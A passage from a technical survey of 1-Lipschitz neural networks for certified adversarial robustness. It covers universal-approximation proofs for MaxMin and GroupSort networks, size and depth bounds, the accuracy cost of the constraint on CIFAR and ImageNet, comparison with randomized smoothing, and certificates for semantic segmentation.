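Anil and colleagues prove a test for universality, the restricted Stone-Weierstrass lemma. It applies to a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with one output, defined on a compact metric space with at least two points. (In ordinary space, compact means closed and bounded.) The family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on that space if it meets two conditions:

- **Lattice.** If f and g belong to the family, so do the functions max(f, g) and min(f, g), taken point by point.
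- **Separation.** For any two different points x and y, and any values a and b that differ by no more than the distance between x and y, some function in the family equals a at x and b at y.

The proof builds the approximation from functions that are correct at only two points each.

1. Choose finitely many points such that every point of the region is within ε/2 of one of them. For each pair x and y of chosen points, take a function from the family that agrees with the target at both. Separation guarantees that one exists, because the target is 1-Lipschitz.
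2. Within ε/2 of y, this function exceeds the target by at most ε, since the two agree at y and each can change by at most ε/2. Fix x and take the minimum of the functions over all y. The result exceeds the target by at most ε everywhere and still equals it at x.
3. For the same reason, this minimum is at most ε below the target near x. The maximum of these minima over all x is therefore within ε of the target everywhere.

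Linear functions already provide separation in the Euclidean norm, so the architecture mainly has to supply maxima and minima. In their Theorem 3, Anil and colleagues show that MaxMin networks can do this under two limits on the weights. For Euclidean distances between inputs, each row of the first weight matrix may have length at most 1. In all later matrices, the absolute values in each row may add up to at most 1. To compute max(f, g) from two networks f and g:

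1. Make the networks equally deep and stack their first weight matrices, so that both read the same input.
2. In the later layers, place their matrices in separate blocks with zeros elsewhere, so that the networks run side by side without interacting.
3. Apply MaxMin to the outputs f(x) and g(x), which gives their maximum and minimum.
4. Select the maximum with the weights (1, 0), or the minimum with (0, 1).

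Neither stacking nor adding zeros changes the largest row length or the largest row sum, so the combined network obeys the same limits.

With spectral norms, the first step fails because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can give a matrix of norm √2. Dividing by √2 brings the norm back to 1, but the network then computes 0.71 · max(f, g), and no later layer can scale it back up. Stacking m linear functions can raise the norm to √m. This doesn't prove that networks with spectral-norm limits are less expressive. For example, they can compute |x| exactly by combining both outputs of MaxMin instead of discarding one. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues found no function that GroupSort networks with these limits failed to approximate, but they left open whether such a function exists.

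### How deep and how large

Theorem 3 does not limit the network's depth. In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) proved that three weight layers with FullSort are enough for functions with one output when distances are measured in the maximum norm. Each weight matrix has a largest absolute row sum of 1. The proof uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a minimum of maxima of linear functions.

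Suppose the function is min(max(p, q), max(r, s)), and at some input the linear functions p, q, r and s equal 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The first layer computes all four and adds 2 to the first pair and 4 to the second, which gives 2.3, 1.8, 4.5 and 4.1. Sorting gives 1.8, 2.3, 4.1 and 4.5, so the offsets keep the pairs apart. The second layer selects the larger value of each pair and subtracts the offsets, leaving 0.3 and 0.5. Another sort puts the minimum, 0.3, first, and the last layer selects it.

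To separate two points, the printed proof uses linear functions whose coefficients are each at most 1 in absolute value, but a linear function is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm only if the absolute values of its coefficients sum to at most 1. Using only the coordinate in which the two points differ most, with the appropriate sign, corrects this step.

Two weight layers do not seem to be enough. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, two-layer networks failed to fit a simple function of two variables that three layers could represent exactly. A two-layer network sorts only once, so it combines the sorted values with the same weights for every input.

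The networks were universal but not easy to train. On handwritten digits, two-layer networks with groups of ten gave the best certificates in the maximum norm, and four-layer MaxMin networks gave the best in the Euclidean norm. Cohen and colleagues saw no overfitting and concluded that optimization was the main difficulty. The theoretical minimum of three layers for FullSort is therefore not a recommended depth.

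Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, show that MaxMin networks can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function with one output. Their networks have the same weight limits as Theorem 3 for Euclidean inputs, and their biases are also bounded. If the function has m pieces on convex regions, 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 weight layers and at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units are enough, whatever the input dimension. For the four-piece W-shaped curve from the section on activations, this gives five layers and 51 units, although two folds can produce the same curve.

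They also prove that a network with h hidden layers needs at least ½ · h · m^(1/h) units to represent a function on a line with m pieces. For 1,000 pieces, this minimum is 500 units with one hidden layer and 10 with ten, which favors deep MaxMin networks over wide ones.

Tanielian and colleagues show that a network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on the d-dimensional unit cube to within ε with size at most a constant times (2√d/ε)^(d²). For a digit image, with d = 784 and ε = 0.1, this expression has about 1.7 million digits. Counting the linear functions in the lattice argument gives a smaller exponent, 2d, and a number with about 3,800 digits.

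No architecture can avoid this growth. The cube has room for 5^784 separate balls of radius 0.1, and a 1-Lipschitz function can have either a bump or a dip of height 0.1 in each. A network with an error below 0.1 has to reproduce all of these choices, so storing it takes at least 5^784 bits, a number with 548 digits. Universality therefore means that a large enough network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but it doesn't help with choosing the network's size. Practical classifiers depend on useful functions being far simpler than arbitrary ones.

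### ReLU with residual connections

Residual connections can make up for ReLU's weakness. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which include the CPL layers described earlier. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer turns a pair (x, y) into

(x + ReLU(y − x), y − ReLU(y − x)) = (max(x, y), min(x, y))

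For (1, 5), this gives (5, 1). A residual ReLU layer can thus do the work of MaxMin, which makes the lattice argument available.

Theorem 3.1 of Murari and colleagues proves universality for functions with one output and Euclidean distances, if width and depth can grow. It sets no limit on the norm of the first linear map, which takes the input to the hidden width, and instead excludes networks that are not 1-Lipschitz as a whole. The layers alone therefore do not guarantee the bound. Existing networks of this type, however, limit the first map's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not show those networks to be universal. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that the residual term is sufficient for expressivity, but it does not establish this for CPL networks as people build them.

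Theorem 4.1 limits every layer and fixes the width at d + 3, where d is the input dimension, or 3,075 units for a CIFAR image. The proof uses d units to store a copy of the input, two to compare values and one to store an intermediate result. The network computes one linear function at a time from the stored input and updates a running minimum. It then merges each completed minimum into a running maximum. Only the depth grows with the number of linear functions.

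The linear maps between the residual layers must satisfy a block version of the row-sum limit, in which the spectral norms of the blocks in each row add up to at most 1. The proof also leaves the stored input unchanged in every residual layer, so the pairwise comparison is the only nonlinear operation. The theorem supports including MaxMin-like comparisons in a residual network but doesn't show that a stack of ordinary CPL layers is enough. Furuya and colleagues extend the theory behind Theorem 3.1 to Lipschitz-constrained transformers.

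### Spectral norms and several outputs

In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that the step from the maximum norm to the Euclidean norm is "not immediate". They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, it is unknown whether universal approximation holds for functions with several outputs. Both statements need some qualification.

Theorem 3 covers Euclidean distances between inputs, since it uses the maximum norm only for the hidden layers. As of October 2026, it was not known whether MaxMin networks are universal when every layer has a spectral-norm limit, as in most certified image classifiers. A proof for GroupSort would also cover the learned splines described earlier, because they are at least as expressive under this limit. Until there is a proof, the case for MaxMin with orthogonal weights rests on experiments. Anil and colleagues note that spectral-norm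 limits often make networks easier to train than row-sum limits do, which is a practical reason to use them despite the weaker theory.

Anil and colleagues observe that their theorem extends to functions with several outputs if changes in the output are measured in the maximum norm. Each output can have its own network, and if no single output changes by more than the input does, the largest of their changes doesn't either.

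*GAN Estimation of Lipschitz Optimal Transport Maps* (2022) extends the approximation results for GroupSort networks to any number of outputs. But changes in different outputs add up in the Euclidean norm. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes that if each of m outputs has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, the Euclidean constant of all the outputs together is only guaranteed to be at most √m · K. For example, the function (x/√2, x/√2) has constant 1. Two staircases that alternate between slopes 0 and 1 can approximate its outputs as closely as desired, but if both rise at the same time, the combined slope is √2. Murari and colleagues also approximate functions with several outputs, but their networks for this case need not be 1-Lipschitz, and they leave enforcing the constraint to future research. Cohen and colleagues had already raised the Euclidean question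 in 2019.

The gap matters for tasks such as denoising, where the output is an image, but classification can avoid it. Let each class's score be the signed distance to the edge of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. Each score is 1-Lipschitz. At an input whose distance to the decision boundary is r, the top score is r and the runner-up is −r, so the margin is 2r. The margin can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance the input moves, which gives a certified radius of 2r/2 = r, the exact distance. By Theorem 3, one MaxMin network per class can approximate these scores as closely as desired. So in principle, row-limited networks can give nearly exact Euclidean certificates for any number of classes.

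### A limit for the maximum norm

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear negative result for robustness in the maximum norm. The result concerns what the paper calls standard Lipschitz networks. In these networks, the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to at most 1, and the activation acts on each unit separately and has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Such activations include ReLU, the absolute value and learned splines.

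They study Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so a nearest-neighbor classifier can certify a radius of 1/2 at every one. But for every symmetric Boolean function of d variables that isn't constant, there is a dataset on which no standard network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) at every point. (A Boolean function is symmetric if the order of its inputs does not matter.)

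The logical OR function, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, shows why. We start from the all-zeros input and switch on one variable at a time, resetting to all zeros each time. For any unit, we add up the absolute changes that these d switches cause.

1. Each input unit responds to only one switch, so its total is 1.
2. A linear layer takes weighted sums with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so no total can exceed 1.
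3. An activation that acts on each unit separately cannot increase any of the changes.

Each class score therefore has a total of at most 1, so the difference between the two scores has a total of at most 2. To classify all d + 1 inputs correctly with margin M, every switch must change this difference by at least 2M. Thus 2Md is at most 2, so M is at most 1/d and the certified radius M/2 is at most 1/(2d). For a digit image with 784 pixels, this bound is 0.0006, about a sixth of one brightness step.

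The same sum shows that a standard network cannot approximate the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1. Every switch should raise the output by 1, but the changes add up to at most 1, so the error must be at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) somewhere. Always outputting 1/2 is only slightly worse, with an error of at most 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove the same lower bound for the k-th largest input, for every k.

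Allowing larger weights does not help certification. If the product of the row-sum norms can be as high as K, the total change can be up to K, so computing the largest of 784 inputs requires K to be at least 784. Because the function's true constant is 1, certificates based on the product bound would be at least 784 times too small. This resembles the limit that Huster and colleagues found for ReLU, but it applies to every activation that acts on each unit separately. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the error of such networks in approximating smooth functions when K limits the product of the norms.

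Sorting avoids the limit because MaxMin can respond fully to a switch in either of its two inputs. A MaxMin network can find the largest of 784 inputs in ten rounds of pairwise comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues prove that some Boolean functions of d variables require a MaxMin network whose depth grows in proportion to d. They recommend a different unit, which outputs the maximum-norm distance between its input and a learned vector. For inputs between 0 and 1, the distance from the zero vector is the largest input. Two layers of these units can represent every Boolean function. Their SortNet design includes both these distance units and GroupSort as special cases, and they report that it achieves better certified robustness than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets.

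Sorting or distance units are therefore a better choice for certificates in the maximum norm than activations applied to each unit separately, including splines. The limit does not apply in the Euclidean norm, where a rotation followed by an absolute value can compute the larger of two inputs. That rotation would break the maximum-norm constraint because the absolute values in each row sum to √2.

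### Linear pieces and curved distances

Networks with MaxMin, absolute value or spline activations are piecewise linear, but the Euclidean distance to a decision boundary usually is not. Leino argued in 2023 that piecewise linear networks therefore need extra capacity to give tight certificates around curved boundaries.

The problem arises even at a corner between two straight lines. Suppose one class occupies the quarter of the plane where x and y are both positive. The function min(x, y) has slope 1 and gives the right class everywhere with only two linear pieces. But at (−1, −1) it certifies a distance of 1, while the true distance to the corner is √2, so the certificate is 29% too small. Including (x + y)/√2 as a third term in the minimum makes the certificate exact at that point and reduces the largest relative error where x and y are both negative to 7.6%. With five evenly spaced directions,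 the error is at most 1.9%. The extra pieces improve the certificate without changing the decision boundary.

In 100 dimensions, the minimum of the coordinates certifies only a tenth of the true distance at the point where every coordinate is −1. The number of directions needed for a fixed relative error grows exponentially with the dimension. However, sorting can produce many linear pieces with few units, since FullSort on 512 values has a different piece for every order. This may be why shallow FullSort networks did so well on the high-dimensional cones described earlier, which are also curved distance functions.

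A 1-Lipschitz network can also use layers that are not piecewise linear, such as L2 pooling. L2 pooling of ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−y) gives the exact distance to the quarter-plane x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 from any point outside it.

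## How much accuracy the constraint costs

Approximation theorems describe what a network of unlimited size could represent. Real networks are limited in size and learn from a limited number of images, and those with useful certificates have so far been less accurate than the best ordinary networks. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint itself causes the loss of accuracy.

### The argument that it costs nothing

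Béthune and colleagues argue that a classifier loses no accuracy by being 1-Lipschitz. Dividing all the scores of a trained network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions.

The argument also holds when each layer has to meet the limit separately. Dividing ReLU's input by a positive number divides its output by the same number. In a ReLU network, we can therefore divide each weight matrix by its norm and adjust the biases to match. This divides the scores by the layerwise product bound and leaves the predictions unchanged.

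Béthune and colleagues add that the constraint limits how steep the scores are, but not the shape of the decision boundary. If two classes are some distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz function, such as the signed distance to the boundary, can separate them without error, however jagged the boundary is. They illustrate this by training a network to fit the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve that is almost a fractal.

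One experiment used CIFAR-100 with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing every image. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units fitted up to 99.96% of the labels. At a radius of 36/255, it certified 38.2% of the training images when trained with cross-entropy and 91% when trained with the HKR loss.

High accuracy and certificates at the benchmark radii do not conflict on the images in CIFAR-10, because images of different classes are far apart. Huster and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, and for 95% of the images it was at least 4.58. They also constructed a function that peaks at each image and falls off at a constant rate. Around those images, it certifies a radius of 2.29, half that distance and 16 times the benchmark radius of 36/255. In the maximum norm, the corresponding separation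 is 0.392, or about 100 brightness steps.

### Why the radius and unseen images matter

Dividing the scores divides the margins by the same factor, so AlexNet's certified radii would be as tiny as before. The rescaling argument therefore proves that accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers exist, but it does not show how accurate they can be at a useful radius.

The random-label experiment includes a useful radius, but only on the training images. On unseen images, the network's accuracy was 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes, and its CRA was zero. Huster and colleagues likewise warn that their constructed function would probably generalize poorly.

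When Béthune and colleagues trained a small network on the real CIFAR-10 labels, their choice of temperature involved a tradeoff between clean accuracy and CRA. One temperature gave 62.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 30.8% at 36/255, while another gave 51.0% clean accuracy and a CRA of 43.3%.

*LiST* (2026) takes the opposite view from Béthune and colleagues and describes the rigid constraint as an obstacle to the large margins that certification needs. But changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the Lipschitz constant, so setting the constant to 1 is only a choice of units. Any loss of accuracy comes from requiring a wide margin, relative to the constant, on images the network has never seen.

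### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows clean accuracy and CRA at 36/255, in percent, as collected by Hu and colleagues for LipNeXt and by Hu, Leino and colleagues for their earlier network. The last two columns are for training with additional images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. A dash marks a case that the comparisons don't include.

| Network | Year | Clean | CRA | Clean, extra images | CRA, extra images |
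|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 2021 | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| SOC | 2021 | 76.3 | 62.6 | – | – |
| CPL | 2022 | 78.5 | 64.4 | – | – |
| LiResNet with added dense layers | 2023 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 2026 | – | – | 92.7 | 81.7 |

As of late 2026, no published Lipschitz network appears to have beaten LipNeXt's figures at this radius. On CIFAR-100, the 256-million-parameter version reaches 57.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% certified robust accuracy without extra training images. The larger version, trained with extra images, reaches 63.6% and 55.2%.

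Clean accuracy and CRA have mostly risen together, so networks did not have to lose accuracy to get better certificates. Most of the progress came from changes other than the method that makes each layer 1-Lipschitz. In 2021, a network of Cayley layers had a CRA of 61.4%. With a modern overall design and generated images, Cayley layers reach 77.7%, and seven methods under these conditions all fall between 76.4% and 78.3%.

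Hu, Leino and colleagues broke down their improvement in the same way. They started from a LiResNet that already used generated images and had a CRA of 70.0%. Adding eight dense layers raised it by 3.4 points, making the dense layers orthogonal added 1.1, giving them residual connections added another 1.1, and making better use of generated images added 2.5.

Progress is less clear at larger radii. At 108/255, AOL's CRA of 49.0% from 2022 is still higher than the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's without extra images. Hu, Leino and colleagues list 51.3% for SLL, which combines CPL with AOL's rescaling, but the LipNeXt comparison gives 47.1% for what appears to be the same network. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt reaches 55.8%. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised CRA by 2.5 points at 36/255 but by less than one point at 72/255 and at 108/255.

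### ImageNet and the effect of size

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 41.2% at radius 36/255. The version trained for radius 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a CRA of 22.4% at that radius. The earlier LiResNet reached a CRA of 35.0% at 36/255 and 14.2% at radius 1.

Increasing model size was not the only way to raise CRA. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had a CRA of 37.6% at 36/255, and adding generated images to its training data raised this to 40.7%. LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters and did not use generated images, scored half a point higher than that.

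Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's width (the number of channels) and depth (the number of blocks). To save computation, they used a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, which makes the task easier than classifying all 1,000. The table shows clean accuracy and CRA at radius 1, in percent.

| Blocks | Channels | Parameters | Clean | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7 | 22.4 |
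| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

At a depth of 32 blocks, doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters and adds 3.3 to 3.8 points of CRA, with no sign of leveling off. Extra depth helps less. Doubling the size of a 256-million-parameter model by adding blocks gains 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 points from adding channels.

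Among five combinations of depth and width that each totaled one billion parameters, the network with 32 blocks had the highest CRA, but the five differed by only 1.4 points. The paper also reports two different CRAs for the network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, 26.8% in the depth experiment and 28.9% in the comparison at one billion parameters. The best depth is therefore uncertain, but the benefit of width is well supported.

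CRA rises steadily with width, but at this rate, raising it from 30% to 60% would require doubling the width about eight more times, or using roughly 100,000 times as many parameters.

### Compared with ordinary networks and randomized smoothing

An ordinary 28-layer network in the Parseval experiments of 2017 reached 95.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on CIFAR-100. LipNeXt's best results are 3 and 16 points lower, even with generated images. On ImageNet, the best unconstrained networks exceed 90% after training on much larger collections, while LipNeXt's 57.0% is close to AlexNet's accuracy in 2012. The loss in clean accuracy is thus small on an easy task with ten classes but large on a hard one with a thousand. However, ordinary networks get almost no certificates.

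Randomized smoothing is the closest competitor to Lipschitz networks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the two as the leading approaches to certification in the Euclidean norm. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared their network on CIFAR-10 with nine smoothing results from 2019 to 2022. The table gives CRA in percent.

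| Radius | Best smoothing result | LiResNet with added dense layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.3 | 69.5 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 52.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.9 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 35.1 |

The published LipNeXt results use other radii, but a partial comparison is possible because CRA cannot rise as the radius grows. The best smoothing method certifies 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, so it must certify at least that much at 108/255 (0.424), where LipNeXt certifies only 55.8%. At 36/255, smoothing certifies at least 79.3% and LipNeXt 81.7%, so either could be ahead.

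On ImageNet, smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz-constrained networks. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), compared with LipNeXt's 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large. Their method uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying the image, and benefits from a classifier trained on additional images.

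Randomized smoothing takes thousands of passes through the network per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification, but the guarantee is still statistical.

Smoothing's lead also bears on the dispute about the constraint, because a smoothed classifier is a Lipschitz function. Let p(x) be the probability that the base network chooses a given class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. Brau and colleagues explain that if we convert p(x) into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, the result has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network is. So functions with a known global Lipschitz constant can certify far more of ImageNet than today's layerwise-constrained networks do. The Lipschitz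 property alone cannot explain that part of the gap, which must come from how these networks are built, how they learn and what data they learn from.

### Capacity and the law of Bubeck and Sellke

For years, the usual explanation for the lost accuracy was underfitting: the networks could not fit the training images with wide margins. Huster and colleagues argued this in 2018, and Prach and Lampert still wrote in 2023 that fitting the training data generally seemed harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing. Hu, Leino and colleagues reported that LiResNet stopped improving much beyond about a dozen blocks and still could not overfit CIFAR-10. The 3.4 points they gained from adding dense layers support this explanation for networks of that kind, though going from eight added layers to sixteen brought only another 0.3 points.

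The random-label experiment shows that capacity need not be a problem on a dataset of this size. The network had only about 4.3 million weights, yet its predictions were certified at 36/255 for 91% of the 50,000 memorized images. Béthune and colleagues trained it without data augmentation. Random crops and flips make the training data harder to fit because they keep changing each image, which may be why much larger networks seemed to underfit.

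Hu, Leino and colleagues also support the case for capacity with a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns n training examples with noisy labels and d input values each, where the inputs have length about 1 and are well spread out. If a network with p parameters of bounded size fits the examples more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

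√(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million. This seems to explain why certified networks have to be so large, but the 4.3-million-weight network fitted its random labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

The units resolve the contradiction. With labels of 1 and −1, a function with constant L can certify a radius of 1/L, so the law limits the radius to about √(p/(nd)). This is for inputs of length 1. If the color values have standard deviation s, a typical image has length s√d after we subtract the average image, and all distances grow by that factor. The limit on the radius becomes

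r ≤ s · √(p/n)

With s = 0.25, p = 4.3 million and n = 50,000, the law allows a radius of about 2.3, far above 36/255 (0.141). For radius 1 on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the law requires only about 20 million parameters, and LipNeXt has two billion. The law is therefore a poor explanation for the low CRA at the benchmark radii. However, it covers only the fit to the training examples, and certifying new images may take many more parameters.

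### Computation per layer

Constrained layers need more computation than ordinary ones, so a fixed compute budget allows only a smaller network or fewer training epochs. In the comparison by Prach and colleagues, SOC runs about five convolutions per layer in training and twelve at prediction time, while LOT runs ten iterations of a matrix algorithm at every frequency. Prach and colleagues gave every method the same training time, so networks with slow layers lost accuracy partly because they completed fewer epochs.

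LipNeXt is a good test of whether slow layers explain the accuracy gap, because its layers add very little computation. Its one-billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while the 86-million-parameter BRONet takes 10.5. This speed made it practical to train networks more than ten times as large, but the one-billion-parameter version improved CRA at 36/255 by only 2.7 points over BRONet without generated images. Slow layers did limit progress, but they explain only a small part of the gap.

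Better software helps the older designs too. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) provides a library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers with less overhead on ImageNet. The library's tests also uncovered critical errors in existing implementations, so there is reason to be cautious about small differences between published scores.

### The amount of data

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert moved away from their earlier emphasis on fitting. They found that robust architectures can overfit the training set, in certified robustness as well as accuracy, and argue that the amount of training data is the main limit. They support this with a theorem on an artificial task where accuracy is easy to learn but robustness is not.

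With 50,000 training examples, each input in the task has 23 values. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last value is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the last value is always correct, but a tiny change to the input reverses its answer. A robust classifier has to use the rule instead, but the training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations and give no information about the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method therefore has a robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

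The theorem shows that robust learning can need exponentially more data than ordinary learning, but it uses data that are structured differently from real photographs. Evidence of a similar effect on CIFAR-10 comes from experiments. Prach and Lampert projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of their variation, and ordinary networks could still classify them accurately. A network that has to tolerate changes of 36/255 cannot rely on such faint features, so it has to learn a harder task from the same images. Brau and colleagues put the measured effect of data on CIFAR-10 at about 5 points of CRA for each doubling of the training set.

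If that rate continued, LipNeXt would need about 20 times as many real images to go from 73.2% to 95%. The rate depends on the network, though. In experiments by Béthune and colleagues, a network with 1.6 million parameters gained only about one point at 36/255 when the training set grew from 25,000 to 50,000 images. More data helps only if the network is large enough and trains long enough to use it.

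Generated images also raise CRA, but it is less clear what this proves. Hu, Leino and colleagues got 69.2% on CIFAR-10 with real images only, 75.4% with generated images only, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. Their generator had learned from the same 50,000 training images, so it had no new photographs to draw on. (They discarded doubtful images with a classifier trained on 940 million other images, but this added only 0.4 points.) They suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify, which leaves the network more capacity for a robust boundary. If so, the gain is evidence of limited capacity as much as of limited data.

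Networks without a Lipschitz constraint also need very large amounts of data to become robust. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. They cite an estimate that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations. The 74% was measured with a different attack size and norm, so it isn't comparable with a CRA, but it shows that much of the difficulty comes from robust learning in general.

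### When certificates overfit

LipNeXt is large enough to have the opposite problem from its predecessors. Hu and colleagues found that as they enlarged it further on the small datasets, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA fell. This begins to show in their CIFAR-10 results without generated images. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and CRA at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered CRA at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images let them use 512 million parameters and improve CRA at every radius.

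Béthune and colleagues argued that a 1-Lipschitz network can be any size without risk of overfitting, provided it is trained with a suitable margin. Their proof bounds the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with the number of input values. For CIFAR images and a margin of 36/255, even their lower bound on the VC dimension has about 6,000 digits. Such a guarantee is useful only when the training set is much larger than the VC dimension, so it doesn't rule out overfitting with 50,000 images.

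Underfitting and overfitting therefore both occur, but in different networks. Small convolutional networks with strong augmentation underfit CIFAR-10, while networks with hundreds of millions of parameters overfit it. On ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images, LipNeXt was still improving at two billion parameters without generated images. Since generated images added 3.1 points to the much smaller BRONet, using them to train a network of LipNeXt's size is an obvious next experiment. Hu and colleagues also propose training on large collections of captioned images as future work.

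## Uses beyond image classification

A Lipschitz certificate needs a distance between inputs, a distance between outputs and a bound that connects them. Brau and colleagues point out that the derivation does not require the inputs to be images. The output does not have to be a single class either, but the guarantee then takes another form, such as a limit on how many pixels an attacker can make the network misclassify.

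### Semantic segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. Each pixel has its own list of scores, so dividing its margin by √2·L gives a certified radius for that pixel, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score map. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, combine these radii into a guarantee for the whole image. It is stronger than treating pixels separately, because an attacker has to divide one budget among them:

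1. An input change of size ε moves the whole score map by at most Lε.
2. Flipping a pixel with radius r requires moving that pixel's scores by at least L·r.
3. Different pixels have separate scores, so the squares of these movements add up. The radii of the flipped pixels therefore satisfy Σr² ≤ ε².
4. In the worst case, the attacker flips the pixels with the smallest radii first. Adding up their squares until the next one would exceed ε² gives the largest possible number of flipped pixels.

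Suppose five pixels have radii of 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. If each pixel is considered separately, only the last is safe. But the squares of the three smallest radii add up to 0.0101, which is more than ε² = 0.01, so an attacker can flip at most two pixels. On an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, a radius of 0.00031 at every pixel is enough to keep an attack of size 0.1 from flipping more than a tenth of them.

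The same sum gives the budget an attacker needs to push accuracy below a threshold γ. For accuracy to fall that low, more than a share 1 − γ of the pixels must be wrong, but the printed formula uses γ in place of 1 − γ. For a threshold of 90%, it adds up nine times as many radii as it should and overstates the safe budget.

Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and tested it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They compared it with an unconstrained network certified by SegCertify, a randomized smoothing method. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to stay correct under any attack of a given size.

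| Radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 81.80% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.34% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

Running SegCertify with 120 passes instead of 60 adds only three seconds, so there is little reason to use 60. With more passes, it certifies more pixels than the Lipschitz network but takes about 600 times as long. The SegCertify figures come from only 100 images. Both radii are small for pictures of this size. A change of 0.1, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each color value by about a seventieth of a brightness step.

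Pixel accuracy can hide poor results on small objects. Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter measure. It is the number of pixels labelled as a class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labelled as that class in at least one of them. For the class "person", the guaranteed IoU falls from 47.37% without an attack to 31.76% at radius 0.01 and 3.83% at 0.1. The printed formulas for this case omit the factor √2. If the code does too, these figures hold only at radii smaller by that factor. On medical images of polyps, the certificate at radius 0.1 guarantees only that the network misses at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels.

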